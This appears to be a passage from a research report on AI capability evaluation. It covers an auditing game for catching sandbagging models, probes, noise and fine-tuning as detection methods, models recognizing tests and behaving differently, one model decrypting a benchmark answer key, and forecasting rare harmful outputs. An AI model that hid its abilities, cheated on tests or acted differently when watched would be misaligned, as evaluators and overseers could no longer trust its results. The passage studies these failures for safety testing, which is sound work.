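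The testers had done better in a 40-hour trial game with simpler models. They caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the decoys. The builders had trained one of the trial models on answers it gave when told to underperform, and it sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes. In the final game, the builders trained the sandbagging models to copy a real weaker model, whose mistakes looked natural.

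### Misses and false alarms

After the game, the two teams together tried more methods and finished experiments that the investigators had not had time to complete. The comparison below includes this later work. By then everyone knew which models were sandbagging, so the later results may make some methods look better than they would in a real investigation.

| Method | Sandbagging it missed | False alarms |
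|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Cedar; only moderate evidence against Oak | Several, including Baobab and Yew |
| Changing the prompt | Cedar | Many |
| Deception probes | Oak | Baobab and Maple |
| Sparse autoencoders | Unclear; suspicious signs in both models | Unknown for the decoys, but likely |
| Training on one demonstration | None, if the demonstration came from the same test | Baobab, the comparison model and most models at tic-tac-toe |

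The investigators read transcripts themselves and used language models to search for suspicious mistakes, but found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. In one question, Cedar had to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones. With the trigger, it gave the correct answer, 11. Without it, Cedar answered 8, and nothing about that answer suggests that it could have done better. It had counted the five trombones as one instrument and given the four chairs a number in its list, despite noting that they weren't instruments. The weaker model that Cedar imitated answered 6.

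Honest models made mistakes that looked deliberate. An automated reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as suspiciously close to half. The investigators also suspected Yew because it kept repeating failed commands. Yew was a copy of the model they were using as their honest comparison, but the builders had padded it with layers that did nothing. This made it look larger, and the investigators expected a larger model to do better.

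The investigators relied mainly on prompting in the first phase. They gave the models worked examples and 16 system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly. They expected sandbagging models to gain much more than honest ones from a changed prompt. But Cedar gained less than the honest comparison model, and some honest models improved when given apparently irrelevant text. An 8-point gain led the investigators to suspect Oak of sandbagging on computer security, but this was one correct result among many false alarms. With so many combinations of model, prompt and test, they also struggled to run each one often enough to rule out chance.

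Deception probes did better. The investigators told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character and recorded its activations as it made true or false statements. They trained a linear probe to tell the two sets of activations apart, then ran it on the test transcripts. Cedar's deception scores were clearly elevated on many tests. Later analysis showed that its scores were higher when it was sandbagging than when the trigger was present, even after controlling for whether its answers were correct.

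But the investigators didn't trust the probes enough to accuse Cedar. The probes also responded to Baobab's double negatives, and the investigators could not distinguish this from a real sign of deception. Maple looked suspicious when they compared its scores with those from a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared with a larger and more varied set. The probe for Oak did not work. Its deception score did not rise when the investigators told Oak to underperform, so they knew to ignore it. After the game, the researchers tried probes trained specifically on sandbagging, but these did no better. They missed Cedar on the general reasoning test and missed Oak altogether.

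A *sparse autoencoder* breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers then try to work out what each one represents. Both sandbagging models had active features related to programming errors, hedging and refusal. But in the original model they were built from, which was not sandbagging and had not refused anything, the most active feature during the tests related to explaining why the model couldn't meet an unethical request. The researchers remained divided on whether this method would have helped the investigators, and they did not try it on the decoys.

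Training on a single demonstration was the most successful method. The investigators chose a problem that a model struggled with, trained the model repeatedly on one correct solution written by Claude, and tested it again. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its trigger, and the gains were largest on the tests where it had been hiding the most ability. The investigators ran out of time to try this on Oak's computer security test. When the researchers tried it later, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, which would probably have been enough to conclude that it was sandbagging. But Oak had been hiding only 13 points, so the size of the gain was a poor measure of the sandbagging.

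Training on a demonstration from a different test worked less reliably. Training Cedar on one science question raised its computer security score by 17 points, because it was sandbagging on both tests. Oak was sandbagging only on computer security, and training it on reasoning or programming did not raise its score there. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not bring out the hidden abilities of either, although earlier experiments had some success with this. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* suggests that those experiments used training examples closer to the tests.

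### Why removal was easier than detection

One demonstration removed the sandbagging in every case, but the investigators couldn't use it to identify which models had been sandbagging, because honest models improved too. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on the science questions. As a test for sandbagging, this was a false alarm, but it was useful for measuring capability. It showed that Baobab could do better than its first test had shown, which an operator deciding on safeguards would want to know whatever the reason.

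To remove sandbagging, testers only have to make sure that no model is left underperforming, and it does no harm if an honest model improves too. Detecting sandbagging is harder because they have to explain why a score rose. In a commentary on their own study, Taylor, Black and colleagues admit that password-locking has the same structure as ordinary under-elicitation, since in both cases some change of circumstances makes the model do better. They could have given the decoys extra training first to leave them little room to improve, but real models don't come to testers in that state.

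Detection is harder still if sandbagging is rare. Suppose ten models in 1,000 sandbag, and a method flags all ten but also flags 20% of the others. It will flag 208 models, of which fewer than 5% are sandbagging. These rates are invented, and the game was too small to estimate real ones, because it had one team of investigators and only ten models, including those in the trial.

AISI still wants better detection, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. According to AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, outside testers also don't always have the access needed to train a model. And open-ended research tasks may have no perfect answer to use as a demonstration. Testers could reward good attempts instead, but a model might deliberately make none, which researchers call *exploration hacking*.

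The game may have been unrealistically difficult in one respect. The builders trained the sandbagging directly into the models, so the models didn't have to reason about when to do it. A model that decided for itself to sandbag would probably have to think about which tests to fail and by how much. Testers could look for this in its written reasoning, but they wouldn't always find it. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites an experiment in which leading models made up false reasoning and evaded monitors 16–36% of the time.

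Taylor and colleagues also suspect that their models had little or no understanding that they were sandbagging, and that probes or questioning might work better on models that did understand this. They had built another model that was more likely to understand it, but it wasn't ready in time for the game.

For now, a developer with access to the weights should train a copy of the model on a few good demonstrations before each dangerous-capability test, whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers investigate this kind of training. Because of what happened with Oak, the demonstrations should come from the same kind of task as the test. The developer should also check that they don't give away the answer. In the tic-tac-toe test, the opposing program always replied with the same moves, so a model could win every game by repeating the demonstration.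 Most models therefore scored close to 100% after training, which is weak evidence of how well they could play against other opponents.

### Adding noise to the weights

Testers can also look for sandbagging by slightly damaging the model. In 2024 Tice and colleagues added random numbers to a model's weights and tested it again. Noise normally lowers a model's score. But the mechanism that holds back a sandbagging model may be more fragile than the ability it hides, so a small amount of noise may disable the mechanism and leave most of the ability intact. If the score rises, testers have a reason to suspect sandbagging.

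Testers try several amounts of noise and calculate

ξ = (highest accuracy at any noise level) / (accuracy without noise)

A model that normally scores 40% but reaches 50% at one noise level has a ξ of 1.25. In principle, this result is easier to interpret than a gain from fine-tuning, because random noise cannot teach a model biology. The test also doesn't require anyone to write a good answer, although the testers still need to be able to mark the model's answers.

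After the auditing game, its researchers tried a variant of this method that added the noise through a small set of extra weights. The average ξ was 1.09 on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it wasn't. For a model that normally scores 40%, these ratios would mean scores of about 44% and 42% with noise. The difference was statistically significant, but the results varied too much between tests to be much use in judging a single model. Cedar reached 1.25 on two tests, but noise also improved its score on those tests when the trigger was present and it wasn't sandbagging.

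The effect was much larger in models that the researchers had only prompted to sandbag, where ξ was typically about 2. Noise may disrupt prompted sandbagging more easily than sandbagging learned in training. Some of the gain in ordinary models may also be luck, since ξ uses the best of several noisy results. Testers could estimate how much by running the unaltered model the same number of times and taking its best score.

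Even a real gain wouldn't prove sandbagging, because noise might also disrupt a harmless habit that was lowering the score, such as giving short answers. The method needs many runs, which take a lot of compute on long tasks, and it requires access to the weights. Anyone with that access can usually fine-tune the model instead. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its own methods, which alter a model's internal computation. Noise therefore seems most useful as a quick extra check on short tests for which nobody can write a demonstration.

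### When models know they are being tested

A model has to recognize a test before it can deliberately underperform on it, and models are recognizing tests more often. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested more often as its training went on. In another experiment, researchers removed examples that mentioned tests from the data for an early stage of training, but the model still came to mention tests more often.

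Models can also recognize a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic looks for signs of this in their activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company did this for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the internal evidence connected awareness of the test to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

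cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43% doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse than it would have otherwise, or by how much. It also comes from an audit designed to examine conduct, so it is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5.2 recognizes a biology exam, still less of how often it deliberately fails one.

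Researchers can estimate how test awareness affects the behaviour of open models by changing their activations directly. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* finds a pattern of activations associated with test awareness, strengthens or weakens it, and measures how the model's behaviour changes. When researchers suppressed features related to testing in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, which suggests that test awareness had been making it behave better than it otherwise would. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that test awareness had already affected the results of alignment tests.

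People without access to a model's activations can compare its behaviour under different prompts. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they could cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour" cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because it came from a couple of days' work and tested only one change to the prompt.

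*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared safety tests with similar situations in real use. It examined how six models responded to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six made the right decision less often in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose substantially raised or lowered its performance, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

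This may explain peralice's result. The added line said that the model was being tested and that the test measured behaviour. A model can easily guess from this that it shouldn't cheat. If that is the explanation, testers should record both whether a model recognizes a test and what it thinks the test is for.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses evaluation awareness together with external validity, or whether test results hold in real use. Besides fixed tests, it lists monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment, and audits in which people look for bad behaviour. Evidence from real use is a sensible addition, since Hsu and Arnesen would not have found their gap from test results alone.

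These findings are all about how models behave, and don't show that any model has a hidden capability. Fable 5.2 was presumably just as able to cheat in the runs where it didn't. But the findings do weaken any argument that a model is safe because it behaved well in tests. To check for hidden capability, an operator could give a model the same problems with and without signs of a test and compare how many it solves. A difference would be a reason to investigate further, but the decoys in the auditing game show that an honest model's score can also change with the prompt.

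### When recognizing a test raises the score

Awareness of being tested can also make a model's score too high. BrowseComp is a benchmark in which models search the web for facts that are hard to find. According to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), Anthropic's model detected that it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key.

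When several copies of the model worked together, Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions, not all of which involved recognizing the test. It blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, and the model still solved eight. The correction lowered the overall score only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

The effect could be larger on a smaller benchmark or one whose answers are easier to find. Anthropic's procedure of rerunning a problem without the leak is a good check, because it shows whether the model can solve the problem properly. Marking all 11 solutions wrong would have underestimated the model. The original transcripts are also useful, because they show the model working out which test it was taking and decrypting the answers. This required skills that BrowseComp was not designed to measure, and an operator concerned about computer security would want to know that the model had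 them.

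## Reading abilities from a model's internals

A behavioural test finds an ability only if the model uses it during the test. Interpretability researchers examine the model's weights and activations, so they might find an ability that no test has revealed. They have had good results with small models and simple tasks. But in nearly every case they already knew what the model could do, or would later learn to do, and used its internals to confirm or explain it.

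### How a small network learned to add

The clearest example is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which trained a one-layer network on modular addition, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, for example, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113 (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but failed on the others until around 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

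Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method by studying its weights after training. It places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. To add a and b, it gives every possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113) for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. For the sum 55 + 71, if the five terms count equally, the right answer, 13, scores 5, while 14 scores about −2. One value of k would not be enough, because with k = 14 alone, the wrong answer 21 would score 0.998, almost as much as 13.

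The researchers checked this account by deleting parts of the computation. Removing the five key frequencies (the five values of k) reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. This is much better evidence than a resemblance between the weights and a formula, because it shows that the network depends on these five frequencies to get its answers.

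They could then build two *progress measures*, which track how far the method has developed during training. *Restricted loss* is the network's error when only the key frequencies are kept in its output, and it falls as the general method improves. *Excluded loss* is the error on the training sums when only the key frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the general method instead of memorized answers.

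| Passes through the data | Error on new sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Both measures changed well before the network could do new sums, because the general method was forming alongside the memorized answers. Training penalized large weights. The general method needed smaller weights than memorization did, so the penalty eventually removed the memorized answers, and accuracy on new sums jumped.

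Here the internals contained something that an ordinary test would have missed for thousands of passes. But the analysis took a lot of manual work, even though the network was tiny and had a single task with answers that anyone can calculate. The researchers also had to learn the five key frequencies from the finished network before they could compute either measure on earlier copies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically apply progress measures backwards in this way. Nanda and colleagues had no general method for predicting when the jump would come. A measure designed for one network also may not suit another. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), networks can learn modular addition by two different algorithms, known as "Clock" and "Pizza".

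### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) changed a model's activations to bring out an ability during training. They trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. When they added the internal component for "blue" to the model's representation of the request, all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps.

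This shows that the model had the ability, because it produced the pictures. However, the researchers could have found the ability without changing the activations, because asking for a stronger blue in the prompt worked just as early. They also knew exactly which picture they wanted and had trained a classifier to recognize it.

In a more realistic experiment with photographs of celebrities, ordinary prompts never produced images of women wearing hats during 2 million training steps, but changing the model's activations began to produce them at around 500,000 steps. The experiments did not include chat models, but they suggest that a chat model may also have an ability long before the obvious request brings it out.

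### Facts a model can recognize but doesn't produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether language models hold more factual knowledge than they express. They listed correct and incorrect answers to each question and used several methods to score every answer. They then measured knowledge as

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

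An *external* scoring method uses only the probabilities of the model's outputs, while an *internal* one can also use its activations. Under the paper's definition, a model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external method.

The researchers tested three open chat models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. The internal method was a linear probe trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

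One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. In 1,000 attempts, Google's Gemma 2 produced "Volvo", which was acceptable, but never the full correct answer, "Volvo Buses", so the researchers added it. Comparing each of these two answers with each of four wrong ones makes eight pairs.

| Scoring method | Highest-scoring answer | Pairs in the right order | K |
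|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of producing the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| Probability of saying "True" when asked if the answer is correct | Volvo Buses and BMW Group, tied | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The probe's average K was 40% higher than that of the best external method (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though sampling the model 1,000 times never produced it.

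These results probably overstate how much hidden knowledge the models have. Gekhman and colleagues tried only three external methods, with one wording of each question. Asking the model whether an answer was true worked much better than the other two methods and was the reason Llama's gap was small, so another prompt might have narrowed the gap further. The probe was also trained on about 2,000 questions, while the external methods had no training. A fairer comparison for a safety test would fine-tune the model on the same questions and then test what it could answer.

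Recognizing an answer is also less useful than producing it. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they added the correct answer wherever it was missing, accuracy reached 32.0%, but someone has to know the answer to add it. The probe could still help a user who has a complete list of candidates, such as all bus manufacturers. The hidden knowledge would then count as a capability, because the user could feasibly use it.

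The researchers could check the model's knowledge against the right answers in a database. If nobody knows the answer, the probe's highest-scoring answer is only a suggestion to investigate. In the Volvo example, "Volvo Buses" had the highest score of the six options, but that score was 0.465, which is below even odds.

### Predicting whether an attempt will fail

Researchers can also use correctness probes on an agent before it finishes a task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes probes that use a model's activations after its first, third, fifth and tenth turns to predict whether the run will succeed.

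A probe like this may learn only which tasks are harder. The study therefore keeps all runs of a task together when splitting the data for training and testing, and also compares successful and failed runs within each task. Without that comparison, a probe that detects difficult programming problems could appear to detect mistakes in the agent's work.

Even a probe that predicts an agent's failures well provides limited evidence of a hidden ability. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a model can represent an answer as wrong without knowing the right one. Evaluators could test whether the probe's information is useful by stopping the agent when the probe predicts failure and letting it try again. If the agent then solves more tasks than it does with the same number of ordinary attempts, the probe has improved elicitation, and the higher score is evidence of the hidden ability.

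### Steering a base model

Given enough attempts, base models sometimes solve problems that seem to need reinforcement learning. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for the same ability by steering base models' activations.

They first used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting an intermediate goal. For each kind, they trained a *steering vector*, a pattern added to the base model's activations to make its output more like the trained model's. As the base model then solved problems, whenever the two models disagreed about the next token, the trained model's activations determined which vector to add.

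To measure how well this worked, they calculated

gap recovered = (steered score − base score) / (trained model's score − base score)

The results below are for a base model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-32B. *Distillation* here means training on worked solutions from a stronger model.

| Training of the reasoning model | Mathematics test | Base | Steered | Trained | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
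| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Distillation | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Distillation | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across all models, steering closed about 76% of the gap for reinforcement learning and 11% for distillation. In the models trained with reinforcement learning, it affected only about 5–12% of tokens. Steering in random directions made performance worse, and choosing the kind of reasoning at random closed only 20–28% of the gap. So the gain came from particular changes at suitable moments, and the base model seems to have already had most of the necessary skills.

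This result is impressive, especially since activation steering did nothing to recover hidden abilities in *The Elicitation Game*. But Venhoff and colleagues needed a finished reasoning model to train the vectors and to choose when to use them, so their method could not have found the ability before that model existed. They also already knew from the model's scores that the ability could be brought out. The low figure for distillation is hard to interpret because distillation may have taught the models new skills, or the steering vectors may have been too crude to bring out skills the models already had, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge.

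Finding a useful direction in a base model's activations isn't enough to show that the base model can use it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that adding a direction from a base model's activations to the related reasoning model makes it backtrack and reconsider its work. Adding the same direction to the base model does not make it backtrack, so the two models share a representation but use it differently.

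### Comparing two versions of a model

To check whether an update has given a model new abilities without repeating every test, an operator can run both versions on the same text and compare their activations. A *crosscoder*, a form of sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one set of features, can separate features that both versions use from those found mainly in one. Venhoff and colleagues cite work that used crosscoders to find features specific to chat training. They add that this method may miss changes in how a model coordinates skills it already has, so they tried to rebuild the trained model's performance by steering.

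A new feature could reflect a new skill, but it could also reflect a change in tone, formatting or refusals, so finding a difference is easier than finding an increase in ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) compares 13 copies of a model saved during reinforcement learning. The success rate on a single attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the proportion of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. A probe for errors worked about equally well on every copy, so it gave no sign of this improvement. A second probe could tell early copies from late ones, which showed that the activations had changed but not whether the model had got better or worse.

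A probe can also become misleading when developers update the model. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a probe on a base model to tell problems with derivable answers from problems without them, then applied it unchanged after reinforcement learning had taught the model to bluff. In ten of these reinforcement learning runs, the probe scored a derivable problem above an underivable one 92–99% of the time, so the information was still there even though the model no longer acted on it. But the scores had shifted so far upwards that the original cutoff would have classified the average underivable problem as derivable.

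Comparing versions is probably most useful for choosing what to test. If a feature that appears only in the update is active on text about breaking into computers, evaluators can run more security tests on both versions. If they find no new features, they still need to repeat the old tests, because the update may use existing features more effectively.

### Forecasts checked against later behaviour

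Some studies from 2026 use a model's internals to predict abilities. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied nine main models with up to 13 billion parameters on simple tasks and combinations of them, such as translating a word and then writing it in capitals. They found that tasks with similar patterns of activation tend to have similar learning curves. They could predict a combined task's curve from those of related tasks, without using its own scores. On average, the predictions explained 68–84% of the variation, depending on the model.

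However, the researchers built each task's pattern from prompts that the model had answered correctly, so they could make the prediction only after the model was able to do the task. The method helps explain how training proceeds, but it would not warn a developer about an ability that no copy of the model had yet shown.

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, proposes an earlier signal, based on the number of independent dimensions a model's activations use on a task. Early in training this number falls sharply and then recovers. For every hard task Billa tested, the fall came before the model learned the task. In Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, the number had fallen and recovered roughly 49,000 training steps before accuracy on a set of logic problems reached 24%, and accuracy later rose to 50%.

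The long gap is weak evidence of a warning, because the number fell early in training for all tasks and so was bound to fall before the model learned any much later ability. Pythia-410M, a smaller version, had the same fall and recovery on the logic problems, but its accuracy reached only 28% and later dropped to 4%. Billa suggests that the signal can show that an ability is coming, though not exactly when, but the smaller model's result suggests that it can't do so reliably.

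*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) is the strongest test of forecasting. It studied *induction*, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, a model with this ability predicts B after the next A. Before a model can do this, part of it usually learns to look back at the previous token. Howe trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their random starting points, and recorded an alarm when this internal signal passed a fixed level. Induction appeared a median of 975 steps later, about 15% of training. A rule based on the training error ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

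Howe then tested the rule on new models without changing it. It predicted that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was right for all ten models in one test and for nine of ten in another, which used a different artificial language. The rule raised no false alarms on models that Howe had prevented from learning induction.

The rule failed when Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for a reason other than induction. It wrongly predicted induction in all ten models that couldn't learn it. Howe fixed this by also requiring early signs of the ability in the model's behaviour, so the most reliable forecast used both internals and behaviour.

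Changing the training settings also more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. Howe therefore replaced the fixed number of steps with a ratio, predicting that induction would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. If the alarm came at step 5,000, for example, induction should appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800. In another new test, the rule's predictions were correct for all five models.

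These forecasts were made before the ability appeared and checked afterwards, but Howe knew which ability to expect and which internal change usually comes before it. For most dangerous abilities, nobody knows of such a change. The makers of the largest models also train each one only once, so they have no similar runs for measuring warning times and no failed runs for measuring false alarms. None of these studies forecasts a new ability in a current chat model.

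A forecast from internals should also do better than a simple behavioural one. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that models that solve more problems over repeated attempts before reinforcement learning also tend to solve more afterwards. An operator can run this behavioural test without examining the model's internals. Internal analysis is more difficult, so it makes sense to ask first whether it would give an earlier warning or fewer false alarms than the behavioural test.

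### The need for labels

To train an ordinary probe, researchers need examples labelled with the property they want to find, such as arithmetic answers marked right or wrong. They cannot label examples of an ability that nobody has thought of, and even for a known danger they may lack enough good examples.

Researchers can let an algorithm find the categories. Venhoff and colleagues used one to sort reasoning into kinds, then had a language model name them. For one model, 14 of the 15 names agreed with a person's. This method can reveal patterns that researchers didn't specify, but somebody still has to work out whether a pattern gives the model an important ability. On a different task, Howe tried a probe that needed no labels, and at first it gave a warning 34,200 steps before the ability appeared. It failed on new runs because it had mostly detected Howe's changes to the training rather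 than the approaching ability.

Another difficulty is that the probe can learn to do the task from its labels. In Billa's experiments, the probes did well at comparing two numbers even when the model's weights were random. A model with random weights hasn't learned anything, so the probe must have learned the comparison from the input. Testers should also run the same probe on an untrained model and on the text alone.

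*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) instead proposes training the model with random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are correct. If the model still improves, it is harder to argue that the training taught it the answers. This method is closer to the fine-tuning tests described earlier than to reading activations, and it has the advantage that the model itself must do the task.

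### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe may find information that the model doesn't use in its answers, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes as a general limitation of probing. *Before the Choice* (2026) says that a probe may also recover its target from information already in the prompt, in which case its success would be little evidence of what the model had worked out.

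Differences in scoring can also make hidden ability look larger than it is. Just before Billa's models learned to multiply a one-digit number by a two-digit one, they got 44–49% of answers right, while the probes scored 76–81%. But the models were scored on whole answers and the probes on each token separately. If a probe gets each digit right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get a whole three-digit answer right only 51% of the time, which is hardly better than the models did.

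The best reply is to change the activations and see what happens. Nanda and colleagues showed that their network relied on certain frequencies by deleting them, and Park and colleagues got their models to draw the missing pictures. If an intervention makes a model complete a task it had failed, and control interventions don't, the ability is real in at least a practical sense, and the testers have a behavioural result as well as an internal one.

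A probe's failure to find an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The model may represent the information in a form that the probe can't read, or the researchers may have looked in the wrong layer. In the auditing game, for example, deception probes missed one of the two sandbagging models.

### Tasks with many steps

Many dangerous tasks take hours and involve tools. A model attacking a computer network may have to plan, search files, write code, read error messages and change its plan. Some of the information it needs will be in its notes or on the network, so no single set of activations can contain the whole ability.

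Researchers can apply probes repeatedly during the task, as in the work on agent failures, and can also look for the separate skills the task requires. But an agent that has each skill may still fail. If it completes each of 20 steps correctly 95% of the time, and any mistake ends the attempt, it will finish only 36% of attempts. The ability to notice and correct mistakes may matter more than any one skill.

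Lacking one of the skills a task combines doesn't reliably rule out success on that task, either. Liu and colleagues compared when models reached a fixed accuracy level on combined tasks and on their parts. In 22 of 76 cases, a model reached that level on the combined task before it did on at least one part. Imperfect tests of the parts may partly explain this, but a developer who relied on those tests would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do the combined task.

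To find out whether a model can do a long task, an operator still has to let it try, with suitable tools and a large budget. Internal evidence can help testers decide which tasks to try and where to put extra effort into elicitation. For example, if a probe suggests that a model represents the steps of an attack, testers can fine-tune a copy on a safe version of the task and see whether it can carry out the steps.

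## Safety margins and rules for testing again

A test before release may cover a few hundred or a few thousand attempts. After release, users may make millions, and some will have better methods than the testers had. An operator who bases a claim about later use on a test result has to allow for both the extra attempts and the better methods, and decide how long to rely on the claim before the model needs another test.

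### Rare successes and large numbers

If each attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that n attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts. The probability that 100 test runs all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so the testers will probably report that they never saw the model do it. If users then make a million attempts, about 1,000 will succeed.

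If a model fails a task in all 100 runs, its highest plausible success rate is about 3%, because a model with that rate would still fail every run about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of runs.

| Test runs, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Successes that rate would bring in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
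| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Few testers could afford the runs in the last row. They would cost $30 million at $10 each, the average for AISI's cybersecurity tests with a 50-million-token limit.

The number of attempts to plan for depends on the task. Deployed models process billions of queries a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025), so a million attempts to get a short piece of dangerous advice is quite possible. A million attempts at a network attack would cost $10 million at $10 each, and each attempt would also need a target.

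The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which usually isn't true. An average success rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean that every prompt works once in 1,000 tries, or that one prompt in 1,000 works every time. In the second case, testers who rerun the same 100 prompts learn almost nothing from the repeats. Users can also go on to succeed far more often than the average, because whoever finds the working prompt can share it, and after that nearly every attempt succeeds.

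### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate how bad the worst query will be in a large deployment from the queries that come closest to producing the unwanted behaviour in a small test. They start with each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's answer shows that behaviour. A query that the model appears to refuse every time may still have an elicitation probability of 0.01%. Testers can estimate this probability by sampling many answers to the same query. They can use less computation by choosing one harmful answer in advance and multiplying together the probabilities the model gives to each token in that answer, given the tokens before it.

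They then turn each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which is higher for more dangerous queries. Among the highest scores, a straight line roughly describes how quickly such queries become rarer:

log(fraction of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to estimate the score that only one query in 10,000 or 100,000 would exceed. They have a theoretical reason to expect a line. The largest values in many kinds of data follow one of a few standard patterns, and one of these gives a straight line on this scale.

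Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the worst of 1,000 has 0.1%. With natural logarithms, −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying this factor again gives the forecasts below.

| Number of queries | −log p for the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
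|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.9 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.9 | 5% |

Nobody looking at the 1,000 test answers would have noticed a problem, but a million queries are forecast to include one that works about once in 20 tries.

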